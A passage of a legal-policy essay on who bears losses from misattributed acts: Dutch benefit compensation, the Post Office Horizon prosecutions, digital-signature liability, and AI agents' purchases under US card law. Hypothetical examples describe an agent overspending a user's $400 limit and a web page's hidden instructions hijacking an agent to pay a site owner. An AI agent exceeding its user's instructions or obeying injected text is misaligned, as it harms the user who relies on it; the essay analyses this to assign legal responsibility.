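Those losses varied widely. A father who repaid €1,500 in instalments and suffered no other harm would receive 20 times what the state took from him. A mother who lost €120,000 because she lost her job and her home would recover only a quarter of that. The government could cover her losses by raising the minimum payment to €120,000, but paying that to 42,000 parents would cost about €5 billion, and most of the money would go to people who had lost much less. Individual assessment directs the money to her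 instead. It is also fairer to taxpayers and, unlike a standard payment, officially acknowledges what happened to her.

To claim more than the minimum, she has to prove her losses. Suppose she was evicted in 2014, a year after the administration demanded €25,000. She may need letters from a former landlord, old payslips and medical records, and some reason to believe that the debt caused the eviction rather than her divorce the same year. The administration first harmed her by insisting on receipts she did not have. Now she must again produce old papers for the state, and she may have lost many of them when she was evicted. Parents with the largest losses are therefore likely to have the worst records.

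Requiring each side to prove only what it has evidence for would reduce this problem. The tax administration knows how much it reclaimed, when, and whom it labelled, so it can calculate that part of the loss without asking the parent for anything. For common consequences such as eviction or bankruptcy, paying a fixed amount on proof of the event would avoid an argument over its exact cost. Michigan's hardship awards similarly recognised such events separately. Only unusual losses, such as the failure of a business, would then need a full investigation.

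The Netherlands set a minimum payment of €30,000 and let parents claim individually for further damage. By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents, nearly half of those the state had recognised, had made such a claim, and more could still do so. These parents began waiting for the additional money after an assessment that had already taken years.

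## Computer records and digital signatures as proof of who acted

The wage records in Michigan were mostly accurate, but the agency wrongly inferred fraud from them. In Britain, the Post Office prosecuted people over losses that often existed only in its accounting software, and the courts presumed that the software was working unless the defendant could show otherwise. With digital signatures, a mathematical check can confirm that someone used a person's key, but courts and lawmakers still have to decide whether that person should be held responsible.

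### How Horizon showed losses that had not happened

Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run local post offices. From 2000 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon used each branch's sales, withdrawals and cash deliveries to calculate how much money the branch should be holding. If Horizon expected £20,000 and the sub-postmaster counted £12,000, the branch had a shortfall of £8,000. The cause could be theft, a mistake at the counter or a fault in the software.

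Alan Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office, and the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) examined how such faults arose. In October 2015 someone at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen stayed open when it should have closed, and each further press of the key recorded the delivery again. Horizon recorded four deliveries, so the branch's accounts showed £24,000 that had never arrived. Fujitsu then found 112 duplicate deliveries at 88 branches over five years. The branches or the Post Office corrected duplicates only when somebody noticed them, but had already corrected most of the 112.

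The judge, Peter Fraser, also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In the original version of Horizon, an inserted transaction usually carried a counter number that no real branch had, which made it identifiable. But staff could also insert a transaction through the branch's own counter, making it look as though someone at the branch had entered it. The Post Office had denied for years that anyone could alter branch records remotely, but Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that he and his colleagues had done so.

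Fraser's finding meant that a log entry under a sub-postmaster's name was no longer good evidence that she had made it, although he did not find that Fujitsu staff had stolen money this way. He called the original Horizon "not remotely robust" and thought the version that replaced it in 2010 was only somewhat better. He wrote that the Post Office's insistence that the system was robust was "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat".

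### Paying for a shortfall or signing for it

The usual contract made a sub-postmaster responsible for losses caused by her own negligence, carelessness or error. In an earlier judgment in the same litigation, Fraser held that this responsibility did not cover shortfalls produced by Horizon. But for almost two decades the Post Office had treated any shortfall as a debt unless the sub-postmaster could explain it.

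At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmistress had to declare how much cash she held before she could carry on trading. If it was less than Horizon's figure, she could pay the difference, agree to owe it or ring a helpline, but Horizon had no button for disputing the figure. If she could not afford to pay, she might declare that the missing cash was there and hope that the error would correct itself. That declaration was false, so the Post Office could prosecute her for false accounting even when it could not prove theft.

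Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a £2,000 shortfall and followed the instructions, but the shortfall doubled. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge. Like the claimants in Michigan whose silence was treated as an admission, she could not rebut the original record and ended up giving its holder more evidence against her.

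Disputing the Post Office's claims was no easier in civil court. Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington, refused to pay the Post Office about £26,000 and represented himself when it sued him. In 2007 the judge held that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to prove they were wrong. He could not, and he went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000. The risk of owing legal costs 12 times the size of the debt would deter most people from contesting it.

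The Post Office brought most of its criminal cases itself, as English law allows private organisations to do. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage* reports that an average of six sub-postmasters or their staff were convicted each year in the seven years before Horizon, and that the rate then rose by 766%, which implies about 52 a year. A better accounting system might also have caught more thieves, so the rise alone did not prove that Horizon was faulty, but it should have made the Post Office ask why so many more people appeared to be stealing.

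A reliable system can still be the most likely cause of a particular shortfall. The Post Office often pointed out that Horizon handled millions of transactions correctly, but to judge an accusation, a court needs to know how often the software fails compared with how often people steal. Suppose that 10,000 branches each submit 12 sets of accounts a year, and that the software wrongly shows a large shortfall in one set out of every 2,000. The software is right 99.95% of the time but still produces 60 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 40, any given shortfall is more likely to be false than real.

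### The presumption that the computer was working

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred English prosecutors from using a computer-produced document unless they showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, and the Law Society Gazette reports the Commission's view that it served "no useful purpose". Courts have since applied an older presumption about machines. Its classic wording, given by the lawyer David Allen Green (2023) in *Computer says guilty*, is that "mechanical instruments were in order" unless there is evidence to the contrary.

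The Post Office had asked for this change. In 1995 the head of its criminal law division wrote to the Commission that the existing rule was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint" and that courts should presume a machine to be in working order. According to the Law Society Gazette, the letter mentioned prosecutions of sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. The writer thought a defendant who doubted the machine could simply argue the point.

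In principle, a defendant needs only to raise a real doubt about whether the software worked correctly. The party relying on it must then prove that it did, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. But raising that doubt depends on evidence that the defendant does not hold. Fujitsu kept a "known error log", a database of faults and their symptoms, along with detailed records of what each counter had done. A sub-postmaster saw only her own screen and the printed totals. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* says that evidence to rebut the presumption that a computer worked correctly is unlikely to be available without access to the system.

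Someone who knew about the Dalmellington fault could have looked for four identical deliveries in the branch's records. Without that knowledge, the sub-postmaster would have had to search every transaction for an error she could not describe. Fujitsu's contract covered a limited number of extracts from the detailed records each year, and Fujitsu charged the Post Office for more, so the Post Office had a reason not to request them. During the Bates litigation, the Post Office resisted handing over the error log and at one point disputed whether such a log existed.

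Seema Misra tried to rebut the presumption at her trial in 2010. Her lawyers hired a computing expert and repeatedly asked for Fujitsu's records, but received too little to identify a fault. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. The jury convicted her of stealing £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes that sub-postmasters were not IT experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills needed to find the faults.

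The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others, including Hamilton's, in April 2021. It found that the Post Office had treated a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a certain loss, then acted as though the accused had to prove no loss had occurred. The Post Office had also failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's problems.

I doubt section 69 would have saved most of these defendants. In 1993 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had allowed a store detective to vouch for a shop's tills because she was familiar with how they worked. The engineer at Misra's trial would easily have met that standard. Many other defendants pleaded guilty, so no court tested the evidence against them. The old rule might have led some lawyers to ask how anyone knew that Horizon was working. But defendants mainly needed the error log, and prosecutors already had a duty to disclose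 material that might help the defence.

### More than 900 convictions and £1.7 billion

Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025), a law firm article, reports that more than 900 people were convicted between 1999 and 2015. Clearing them one at a time would have taken years, and some were too ill or too distrustful to appeal. Parliament therefore quashed convictions as a group for England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 24 May 2024, and Scotland passed its own law. Ministers accepted that a few guilty people would benefit. To receive compensation, each person must sign a statement that they did not commit the offence, much as American identity theft victims swear that a debt is not theirs.

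The Post Office settled the Bates case, brought by the group that exposed the faults, for £57.75 million in December 2019. Most of the money went to legal costs and the company that had funded the claim, leaving about £20,000 for each claimant. The government later set up a separate scheme for them. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) gives the progress of the main schemes.

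| Who the scheme is for | Full claims received | Settled | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who suffered shortfalls but were neither convicted nor part of the Bates case | 14,609 | 12,260 | £1,026m |
| Members of the Bates group without convictions | 486 | 457 | £235m |
| People with quashed convictions | 535 | 505 | £319m |

The total, including an appeals scheme and an earlier scheme for overturned convictions, came to about £1,666 million for more than 13,300 claimants. Lloyd (2026), in *Post Office scandal*, reported that it had passed £1.7 billion by October and that people wrongly prosecuted had until the following summer to apply. Far more people paid for false shortfalls than went to court over them, so the number of convictions greatly understates how many people the misattributions harmed.

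The schemes are also expensive to run. The government's *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026) records £126.1 million in legal costs, or nearly 8p for every pound paid out, excluding the fees of the claimants' own lawyers. Taxpayers bear these costs because the state owns the Post Office. The Post Office could have disclosed the known error log to each defendant for a tiny fraction of that amount.

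### Attempts to change the rule

In May 2022 a minister said the government had no plans to review the presumption because it applied widely and defendants could rebut it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022). The Ministry of Justice asked for views in January 2025. It suggested keeping the presumption for evidence that a device merely records and changing the rule for evidence that software generates.

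That boundary will be hard to apply. The ministry would put Horizon's accounts on one side, and text messages and breathalyser readings on the other. But software inside a breathalyser calculates the reading, so the exception seems to exist more because there are so many drink-driving cases than because the evidence is different. A website's log of which account placed an order could fall on either side, because it records an event but the site's software attributes that event to an account.

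Opponents of reform reasonably worry that if prosecutors had to prove that every phone and camera worked, defendants could delay thousands of simple cases by demanding certificates that nobody seriously needed. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a reply in the House of Lords from Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters. He cited a minister's letter, which said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that German systems must pass formal tests, and that India has a strict process for authentication. He said that these countries' "criminal processes have not ground to a halt".

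Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 in February 2026, arguing that the presumption had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases. In March she proposed a more flexible rule, which would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it or they were satisfied it was reliable. She withdrew both amendments. Arbuthnot had the impression that the minister would use the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run criminal cases, and asked her to consider civil cases too. Castleton, for example, went bankrupt after a civil case.

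Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how someone without proper access to a system could argue that it was wrong, according to Parallel Parliament. A rule of court could address this problem by requiring the record holder to hand over its list of known faults and the record of who could alter the data whenever a defendant gives a sensible reason for doubt. This would not affect most drink-driving cases. Probable Futures, an academic research project, went further in its response to the ministry, saying that prosecutors and software developers should have to prove that a system is reliable.

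Horizon may not have been the only faulty system. Some branches used earlier accounting software called Capture, which the Post Office supplied. The government has agreed to compensate Capture users, but Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

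### What a digital signature shows

A digital signature is much harder to fake than an entry in a branch's accounts. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that she keeps secret and a public key that anyone may see. To sign a loan agreement:

1. Her software reduces the agreement to a short string of digits, called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters a word.
2. It combines the hash with her private key to produce the signature.
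3. The lender uses her public key to check that the signature matches both the agreement and the key.
4. The lender looks at a certificate, in which a company vouches that the public key belongs to her.

If someone changes the loan from £1,000 to £10,000 after the borrower signs it digitally, the signature check fails. If the check succeeds, the lender can be confident that someone used the borrower's private key to sign exactly that document.

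The lender still doesn't know who used the key. Her son may have picked up her phone and typed the code he had seen her use. Malware may have shown her one document and signed another. The company that issued the certificate may have given it to an impostor. Or she may have signed the document herself, but under threat or without understanding it. A signed permission for an AI agent doesn't rule out these possibilities either.

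Security engineers often say that digital signatures provide "non-repudiation", meaning that the signer cannot later deny having signed. Adrian McCullagh and William Caelli criticised this use of the word in *Non-Repudiation in the Digital Environment* (2000). The law has always let people repudiate a signature by arguing that it was forged or obtained through fraud or undue pressure. When the alleged signer says it was forged, the party relying on the signature normally has to prove that it is genuine. McCullagh and Caelli warned that the engineers' definition implicitly moves that burden to the signer. They thought the use of a key could be strong evidence of what its owner did only if the computer using it was trustworthy, which ordinary home computers were not.

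### Four rules for the same signature

Suppose a furniture company's bookkeeper keeps the company's signing key on a laptop, and her brother uses the key to order $50,000 of timber, which he sells. The signature is valid, but the company knew nothing about the order. Whether the company has to pay the supplier depends on which rule applies.

Almost every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under section 9, an electronic signature belongs to a person if it was that person's act, and either side may use any evidence to show whether it was. The supplier can point to the strength of the security procedure, but that strength creates no legal presumption. The Act's drafters chose not to copy some states' earlier laws, which contained presumptions in favour of secure signatures. If the court believes that the brother acted alone and without authority, the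 signature is not the company's act.

A party can also lose under Section 9 if it does not explain its own system. In *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto Group* (2014), a California car dealer tried to hold an employee to an arbitration agreement that carried his name, a date and the words "electronic signature". He did not remember signing it. A manager stated that he had, but never explained how she knew or whether only someone with his password could have placed the signature there. The appeals court refused to enforce the agreement and added that the missing proof would not have been difficult to provide.

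The supplier does better under Article 13 of the Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which the United Nations' trade law commission (UNCITRAL) published in 1996 for countries to adopt. A recipient may treat a message as the supposed sender's if the recipient properly applied a check that the supposed sender had agreed to, or if the message came from someone whose relationship with the supposed sender or its agent gave them access to its method of identifying itself. The brother got the key through his sister, who was the company's agent, so the supplier can rely on the order. The supplier loses that protection once it has been told that the order was not the company's and has had time to react. If it relies on the relationship alone, it also loses protection once it should have realised this with reasonable care.

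The reasoning resembles Calabresi's. The company chose the bookkeeper and could have locked up the laptop, while the supplier knew nothing about either. But the rule applies to the supplier's customers even when they took sensible precautions, because it depends on how the thief got access and not on whether anyone was careless. By contrast, Australia's Electronic Transactions Act 1999 binds the supposed sender only if she sent or authorised the message, unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

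In the European Union, a qualified electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one under Article 25 of the eIDAS Regulation of 2014. It requires a certificate from a supervised provider and an approved device for creating signatures, and the signer must be able to keep the key under her sole control with a high level of confidence. The regulation does not settle who wins a dispute when someone else uses the key, so national rules of evidence matter. Italian law presumes that the holder used the signing device unless she proves otherwise. German courts treat a verified qualified signature as genuine unless specific facts raise serious doubt that the holder made the declaration. If a bookkeeper used her employer's key to order timber, a German employer might raise that doubt by showing that the timber went to her brother's yard, while an Italian employer would have to persuade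 the court that someone else placed the order.

The regulation does put one burden on the issuer. If a qualified provider breaks its obligations, for example by certifying an impostor, and someone suffers a loss, the law presumes the provider was at fault unless it proves otherwise.

### When a company owes money it never agreed to send

American law is strictest with businesses that move money by bank transfer. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted, a customer generally does not have to pay for an unauthorised payment order. But the customer and the bank usually agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a security question. If that procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank proves that it complied in good faith, the order binds the customer even if a thief sent it.

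The customer can still avoid the loss by proving that the thief did not get in through the customer's staff or equipment, or through information from a source the customer controlled. Having taken good care of all three is not a defense. A company whose laptop shows no sign of an intruder may find its case as hard to prove as the woman in the earlier example who denied applying for a loan. This rule doesn't apply to consumers' electronic payments, which Article 4A leaves to the Electronic Fund Transfer Act.

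In *Patco Construction Co. v. People's United Bank* (2012), a federal appeals court ruled that a bank's security procedure was not "commercially reasonable". In May 2009 thieves had used the login details of Patco, a Maine construction company, to order transfers of about $589,000, of which the bank blocked or recovered about $243,000. Patco's normal orders had risk scores between 10 and 214. The bank's software gave the first fraudulent order a score of 790, but nobody at the bank looked at the scores. The bank also asked its security questions for every payment over $1, which gave spying software many chances to record the answers.

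In *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), thieves sent $440,000 from a Missouri company's account to Cyprus. The bank had twice offered the company a system in which one employee enters a payment and another approves it. The company had declined because it sometimes had only one person in the office. An appeals court held that the company had to bear the loss.

Both results fit the principle that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it cheaply. *Patco* also gives banks a reason to review their own security alerts. But the rule works only for customers who can understand a security offer, refuse it and insure themselves against the consequences, and a family choosing a bank account does not negotiate its login procedure.

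### Loans that relatives sign with a BankID

Banks in Norway issue BankID, an electronic identity that people use to log in to public services, approve payments and sign loans. For years it typically required a password and a code from a small device. A husband who knows his wife's password and has access to her device can borrow 200,000 kroner in her name, have the money paid into an account he controls and spend it before she finds out about the loan.

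The lender can pursue her in two ways. It can argue that she agreed to the loan, but a signature someone else made without authority generally doesn't bind her, just as a forged paper signature wouldn't. It can also argue that she was careless with her password or device and must compensate it for the loss. The second claim can cost her as much as the loan, so winning the argument about who signed may not help her.

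In October 2020, Norway's Supreme Court considered whether a woman had to compensate a lender after her husband used her BankID to borrow money (HR-2020-2021-A). The court found that she had not been negligent and did not have to pay. The ruling protected careful spouses, but it left others to argue about where they had kept the device and whether a husband could have watched them type. American debit-card law avoids that dispute by disregarding whether the cardholder was careless.

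Denmark's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that a loan agreement made by misusing someone's NemID, Denmark's digital ID at the time, did not bind the holder. Sweden's Supreme Court was stricter with the holder in 2017. It ruled that once the lender has shown that the electronic signature is technically sound, a person who says someone else used it must produce evidence of that, although she does not have to meet the usual civil standard of proof. A wife may be able to do this by showing that the money went into her husband's account, but payment into a joint account could be consistent with either spouse having signed.

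Norway then changed its law. Under its new Financial Contracts Act, in force since January 2023, a victim normally owes at most 450 kroner for misuse of her electronic signature, or 12,000 kroner (roughly €1,000) if she was grossly negligent. She can be liable for the whole sum if she acted fraudulently, or if she deliberately broke the security rules when she must have realised that misuse was an obvious danger. In the example, a grossly negligent wife would owe at most 6% of the 200,000 kroner.

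The exception could still catch people who need help. An elderly man who gives his daughter his code device so that she can pay his electricity bill has deliberately broken the rules. Whether he must have realised that she would take out a loan depends on his state of mind, and he may have trusted her completely.

The limit also makes collusion more attractive. A couple could borrow together, hide the money and have the wife deny any involvement. Lenders can reduce that risk by checking who controls the receiving account, waiting a day before paying out a large loan and phoning the borrower on a number they already hold. These checks slow down honest customers, and a determined husband may get around the phone check by answering the call himself. But under the old law, a lender that expected repayment from the wife had little reason to try them.

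### The critics and the needs of trade

*Electronic Commerce: Who Carries the Risk of Fraud?* (2000), by Nicholas Bohm, Ian Brown and Brian Gladman, compares online banking with cheques. A British bank that pays a forged cheque normally bears the loss, because a forged signature, however convincing, is not an instruction from the customer. When banks moved online, their terms often made customers responsible for whatever anyone did with their passwords. Bohm, Brown and Gladman expected digital signatures to extend this shift, and thought it unfair because customers could not secure the computers that held their keys. They also argued that banks could choose better technology, but would have less reason to pay for it if customers bore the losses.

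Some of the technical criticism from 2000 is out of date. Phones now often keep keys in a protected chip and ask for a fingerprint, which makes copying a key remotely much harder than stealing a file from a home computer. But a relative can still learn the phone's code, and a fraudster can call and persuade someone to approve a request she does not understand. Better key protection makes it more likely that a disputed signature came from the owner's device, but it does not show that she knew what she was signing.

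Traders have a good argument for holding owners to signatures made with their keys. A supplier in another country cannot inspect the buyer's laptop or question her family. If any customer could cancel a contract by saying that someone had borrowed her key, the supplier would have to wait, demand a deposit or charge everyone more. The owner is also often the only person able to guard the key and report its loss. Large companies that exchange thousands of orders a day may sensibly agree in advance that a valid signature is final, since each can price the risk and will sometimes benefit from the rule.

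Someone other than the supposed signer can provide the certainty the supplier needs. Card issuers, for example, usually cover fraud claims on online payments that passed their login check. The issuer of a digital identity could offer lenders a similar guarantee and charge for it. It would then have to choose between spending money on stronger checks and paying claims, and lenders could judge from the price of the guarantee how far to trust the signature.

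## Who answers for an AI agent's acts under present law

Suppose a woman tells an AI agent to book her a flight for under $400, and it buys a non-refundable ticket for $900. Unlike the victims of borrowed keys and forged loans, she can't say that a stranger used her account, because she asked the agent to spend her money. She can try to recover the money from her bank, the airline or the company that supplies the agent. Lawmakers wrote most of the American rules with human helpers in mind, and those rules tend to protect the bank and the airline.

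### Paying by debit card

Regulation E limits a consumer's losses only if the payment was "unauthorized". Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, this means a payment that someone else initiated without actual authority and from which she received no benefit. The definition excludes payments by anyone to whom she gave her card or login, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. The official commentary adds that she is "fully liable" when a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority she gave.

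If she had lent the card to her brother with the same instructions, she would therefore owe all $900. If she had written her PIN on the card and a thief had found it, she would owe at most $50, as long as she reported it promptly. The rule is harsher on misplaced trust than on carelessness because the bank can't hear what she tells her brother. Without the rule, the two of them could spend the money and then claim that he had exceeded her instructions.

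Whether the same rule covers an AI agent depends partly on the word "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither, but the bank still has arguments against her. If a company runs the agent, the bank can say she gave her card to that company. If the agent runs on her own computer, the bank can say it is her tool and she made the payment herself.

She must also have received no benefit, which is hard to argue if she takes the flight. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American retail banks, wrongly suggests in its white paper *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) that a benefit restores the consumer's protection.

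The association calls it unclear, at best, whether the rule about handing over a card applies to AI agents. In its briefing *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, the law firm Goodwin considers disputes between users and their banks "largely settled" in the banks' favour, whether the helper is human or AI. Goodwin's reading fits the rule's wording better, at least when a company operates the agent, but the firm cites no court ruling about an AI agent.

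The woman can prevent further losses by telling the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments. Disconnecting the agent in its own app does not notify the bank. If the agent has been using her ordinary card number, the bank may not be able to tell the agent's next order from hers, and may have to cancel the card.

### Paying by credit card

A credit card payment is unauthorised only if the person who made it lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority". State law determines whether the person had that authority. If a relative or colleague exceeds the cardholder's instructions, the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* applies the same rule as for debit cards.

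The closest human parallel is a 1978 Alabama case, summarised in Quimbee's *Martin v. American Express, Inc*. Robert Martin lent his credit card to a business colleague and, by his account, told him to charge no more than $500. The next bill was about $5,300. Martin argued that he owed only $50 because the excess was unauthorised, and lost. A Louisiana court later found the decision persuasive in *Cities Service Co. v. Pailet*. If a card user can bind the cardholder after spending more than ten times the limit, courts are unlikely to rule differently when an AI agent spends $900 on a $400 instruction.

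Apparent authority can also grow over time. In a federal appeals case available on FindLaw, an employee named Moore used the employer's American Express card without permission. The court held that the employer had created apparent authority by continuing to pay the charges. Someone who pays for several of an AI agent's excessive purchases before complaining may weaken her case in the same way.

She can also use credit card law to dispute the ticket itself. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* (2018), she can dispute goods or services "not accepted by the consumer or the consumer's designee", or not delivered as agreed. According to the CFPB, she does not have to contact the airline first. But the airline agreed to provide a $900 seat and is ready to do so. It can also argue that the agent was her designee and accepted the ticket. Her claim would be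 much stronger if the agent had ordered a morning flight and the airline had issued a ticket for an evening one.

She may still get her money back. Goodwin expects some users who regret an agent's choice to report it as a failure of acceptance or delivery. A bank employee, who spends three minutes on a typical card dispute, may not distinguish regret from a real failure. Goodwin notes that in practice the merchant bears the loss.

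Even a careful investigation could miss the error. The CFPB's commentary suggests comparing a disputed purchase with the cardholder's spending history, home and usual shops. These checks can expose a thief, but they may not flag a ticket in the woman's own name for a flight from her local airport. The issuer may also ask what authority she gave the agent. That is the right question, but probably only she and the agent's provider can answer it.

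### Whether the ticket contract binds her

Even if her bank refunds the payment, the airline can claim that she still owes the fare. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which New York has not adopted, two computer programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Under the Act's official comments, such a program is a tool, and its user is generally responsible for the results. The airline's website and the woman's agent can therefore make a binding contract while she is asleep.

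Ordinary contract law still applies, including its rules on mistakes. American courts may release someone from a mistaken contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake. An airline has no reason to question an order for one $900 ticket, but it should notice if an AI agent buys 500 tickets for one passenger.

The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) takes a similar approach. It attributes a system's actions to the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed on another method. The other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. The airline would probably win under the Model Law too, though the law has no force until a country enacts it.

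The airline's position would be weaker if the agent had shown it a signed mandate with the $400 limit, because the airline would have known that the order was a mistake. This gives sellers a reason not to ask about limits, since an airline that never sees the instruction can keep the sale.

Courts have little experience with contracts that software makes on unexpected terms. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault on a currency exchange led trading programs to swap ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the exchange had no right to do so. To decide whether B2C2, the firm that gained from the trades, had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the court examined what the firm's programmer knew when he wrote the software. That test suited software that followed fixed rules, but it is hard to apply to an AI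 agent because nobody writes out its decisions in advance.

European law may give her a better argument. Before a consumer places an online order, the trader must make sure that they explicitly acknowledge the obligation to pay, usually by clicking a button. Otherwise, the consumer is not bound. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, considers it unclear whether an AI agent can give this acknowledgement for a consumer. If it can't, she might not be bound by the contract at all, even if the ticket had cost less than $400. A court could avoid that result by treating the agent's click as her own.

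The quickest remedy may be a long-standing US airline rule that isn't specific to AI. Airlines must let passengers hold a fare or cancel a booking free for 24 hours if they book directly with the airline at least a week before departure. This helps only if the agent tells the passenger what it has bought before the 24 hours end.

### When a thief, a web page or a fault is to blame

The outcome changes if someone else caused the purchase, although the bank may see much the same payment in each case.

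| What happened | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| Her own agent overspent or malfunctioned | she probably owes the full price | she probably owes the full price |
| A thief used her stolen login or card number | she owes little if she reports it promptly | she owes at most $50 |
| A fake agent tricked her into handing over her card | the same limits as for theft | the same limit as for theft |
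| Hidden instructions on a web page hijacked her agent | unsettled | unsettled, but the wording helps her more |
| An agent she never set up used her stored card | depends on who ran it and how it got the card | depends on who ran it and how it got the card |

If a thief steals a cardholder's login and has his own agent buy a ticket, the software makes no legal difference, and the usual limits on a theft victim's liability apply. If the thief ordered online using only the details printed on her credit card, she owes nothing, because the issuer had no way to identify who was using it. The rule that holds people responsible when they hand over a card has an exception for fraud, so it shouldn't apply to someone who gave her login to a criminal posing as a travel assistant.

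Payments caused by hidden instructions are harder to classify. Suppose a travel site contains text, invisible to her, that tells any visiting AI agent to pay the site's owner $900 for a worthless discount pass. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The bank can argue that the agent she trusted made the payment. She can reply that the site's owner initiated it by deceiving the agent, and that she never gave him her card.

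A small difference in wording between the official commentaries could make her case stronger with a credit card than with a debit card. The credit-card commentary counts a transaction as unauthorised if someone obtained the card from the consumer by fraud "or otherwise initiated the transaction" by fraud. The debit-card commentary mentions only a person who obtained the card or login from the consumer through fraud, though she could still rely on the general definition of an unauthorised payment. With either card, she is in a better position than someone whom a caller tricked into sending money by Zelle, because she did not send the money herself.

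A malfunction in the agent does little to change her position with the bank. If a fault makes the agent read $900 as $400, it has still exceeded her instructions, and the commentary contains no exception for honest mistakes. The fault matters mainly in a claim against the provider.

Finally, suppose a phone maker's update adds a shopping agent that uses a card the phone's owner had stored for her own purchases. The commentary's rule on helpers who exceed their authority applies when a consumer both provides a card and grants authority to use it, and she granted none. But the regulation itself excludes payments by a person to whom she provided the card, without mentioning authority. A court would have to decide whether storing a card for one purpose means providing it for others.

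### The claim against the agent's provider

Goodwin regards disputes between users and their agents' providers as the main legal risk, and expects the outcome to depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. The woman's claim is fairly simple if she can prove that she set the $400 limit. In Goodwin's own, more difficult example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated preference but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She could argue that any sensible agent would have known she needed to catch the second plane, while the provider could argue that she never asked for a longer connection.

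A human travel agent would owe her duties of care and loyalty. The Consumer Bankers Association reports disagreement over whether software can be a legal agent, because the usual definition assumes the agent can agree to act for someone. If software owes no duty of loyalty, its provider might earn a commission on the $900 ticket without having to put her interests first. Hiding that commission could still break laws against deceptive business practices.

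Product liability law may not help with an overpriced ticket. American courts generally use it to compensate for injury and for damage to property other than the product itself, and leave purely financial losses to contract law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product but also excludes purely financial loss. Her contract with the provider, which the provider wrote, is therefore likely to matter most.

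Providers of online tools commonly include arbitration clauses that prevent customers from suing as a group. If she takes the flight, she loses at most the $500 above her limit, which would not pay for much of a lawyer's time. Participants in the association's discussions doubted that many consumers would pursue such small claims. A provider could overcharge thousands of people by a few hundred dollars each and face very few cases.

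### What the card networks require

Card networks have begun to regulate agents through their own contracts. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that let users pay through AI agents to register with it. These companies must verify the user and her instruction, enforce controls that match what she allowed, and keep records of each transaction. A provider that followed these rules should have stopped the $900 payment. If it didn't, Visa could penalise it, but the penalty would not refund her. She could still sue the provider for exceeding her instructions, even if it had followed the rules.

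The networks' "zero liability" promises do not clearly cover her loss, because they apply to unauthorised payments and her bank will say that she authorised this one. A guarantee against agents' mistakes would help, but its value would depend on how the issuer defined a mistake. Spending $900 against a $400 limit is easier to define as a mistake than booking an impossibly short connection, and an issuer that covered every disappointing purchase would attract false denials from customers.

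Her protection also depends on how the agent pays. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower fees may use new payment systems, some based on cryptocurrency, which may lack chargebacks and liability limits. An agent could save her $10 on the fare by choosing a payment method that gives her no way to dispute the charge. The association's members issue cards, so it has an interest in this warning, but the risk is real because she may never see which method the agent chooses.

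Businesses have less protection still, because a bank transfer that a company's agent orders falls under the stricter rules of Article 4A.

### What remained open in late 2026

In June, the payments news outlet PYMNTS described liability to consumers as "wide open" in *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported in September that US federal banking agencies had spent the year putting such agents outside their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, described the Trump administration's support for using legal liability to enforce AI safety and expected conflicts over who would pay. That general support does not establish how a bank should handle a particular purchase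 by an agent, such as an expensive plane ticket.

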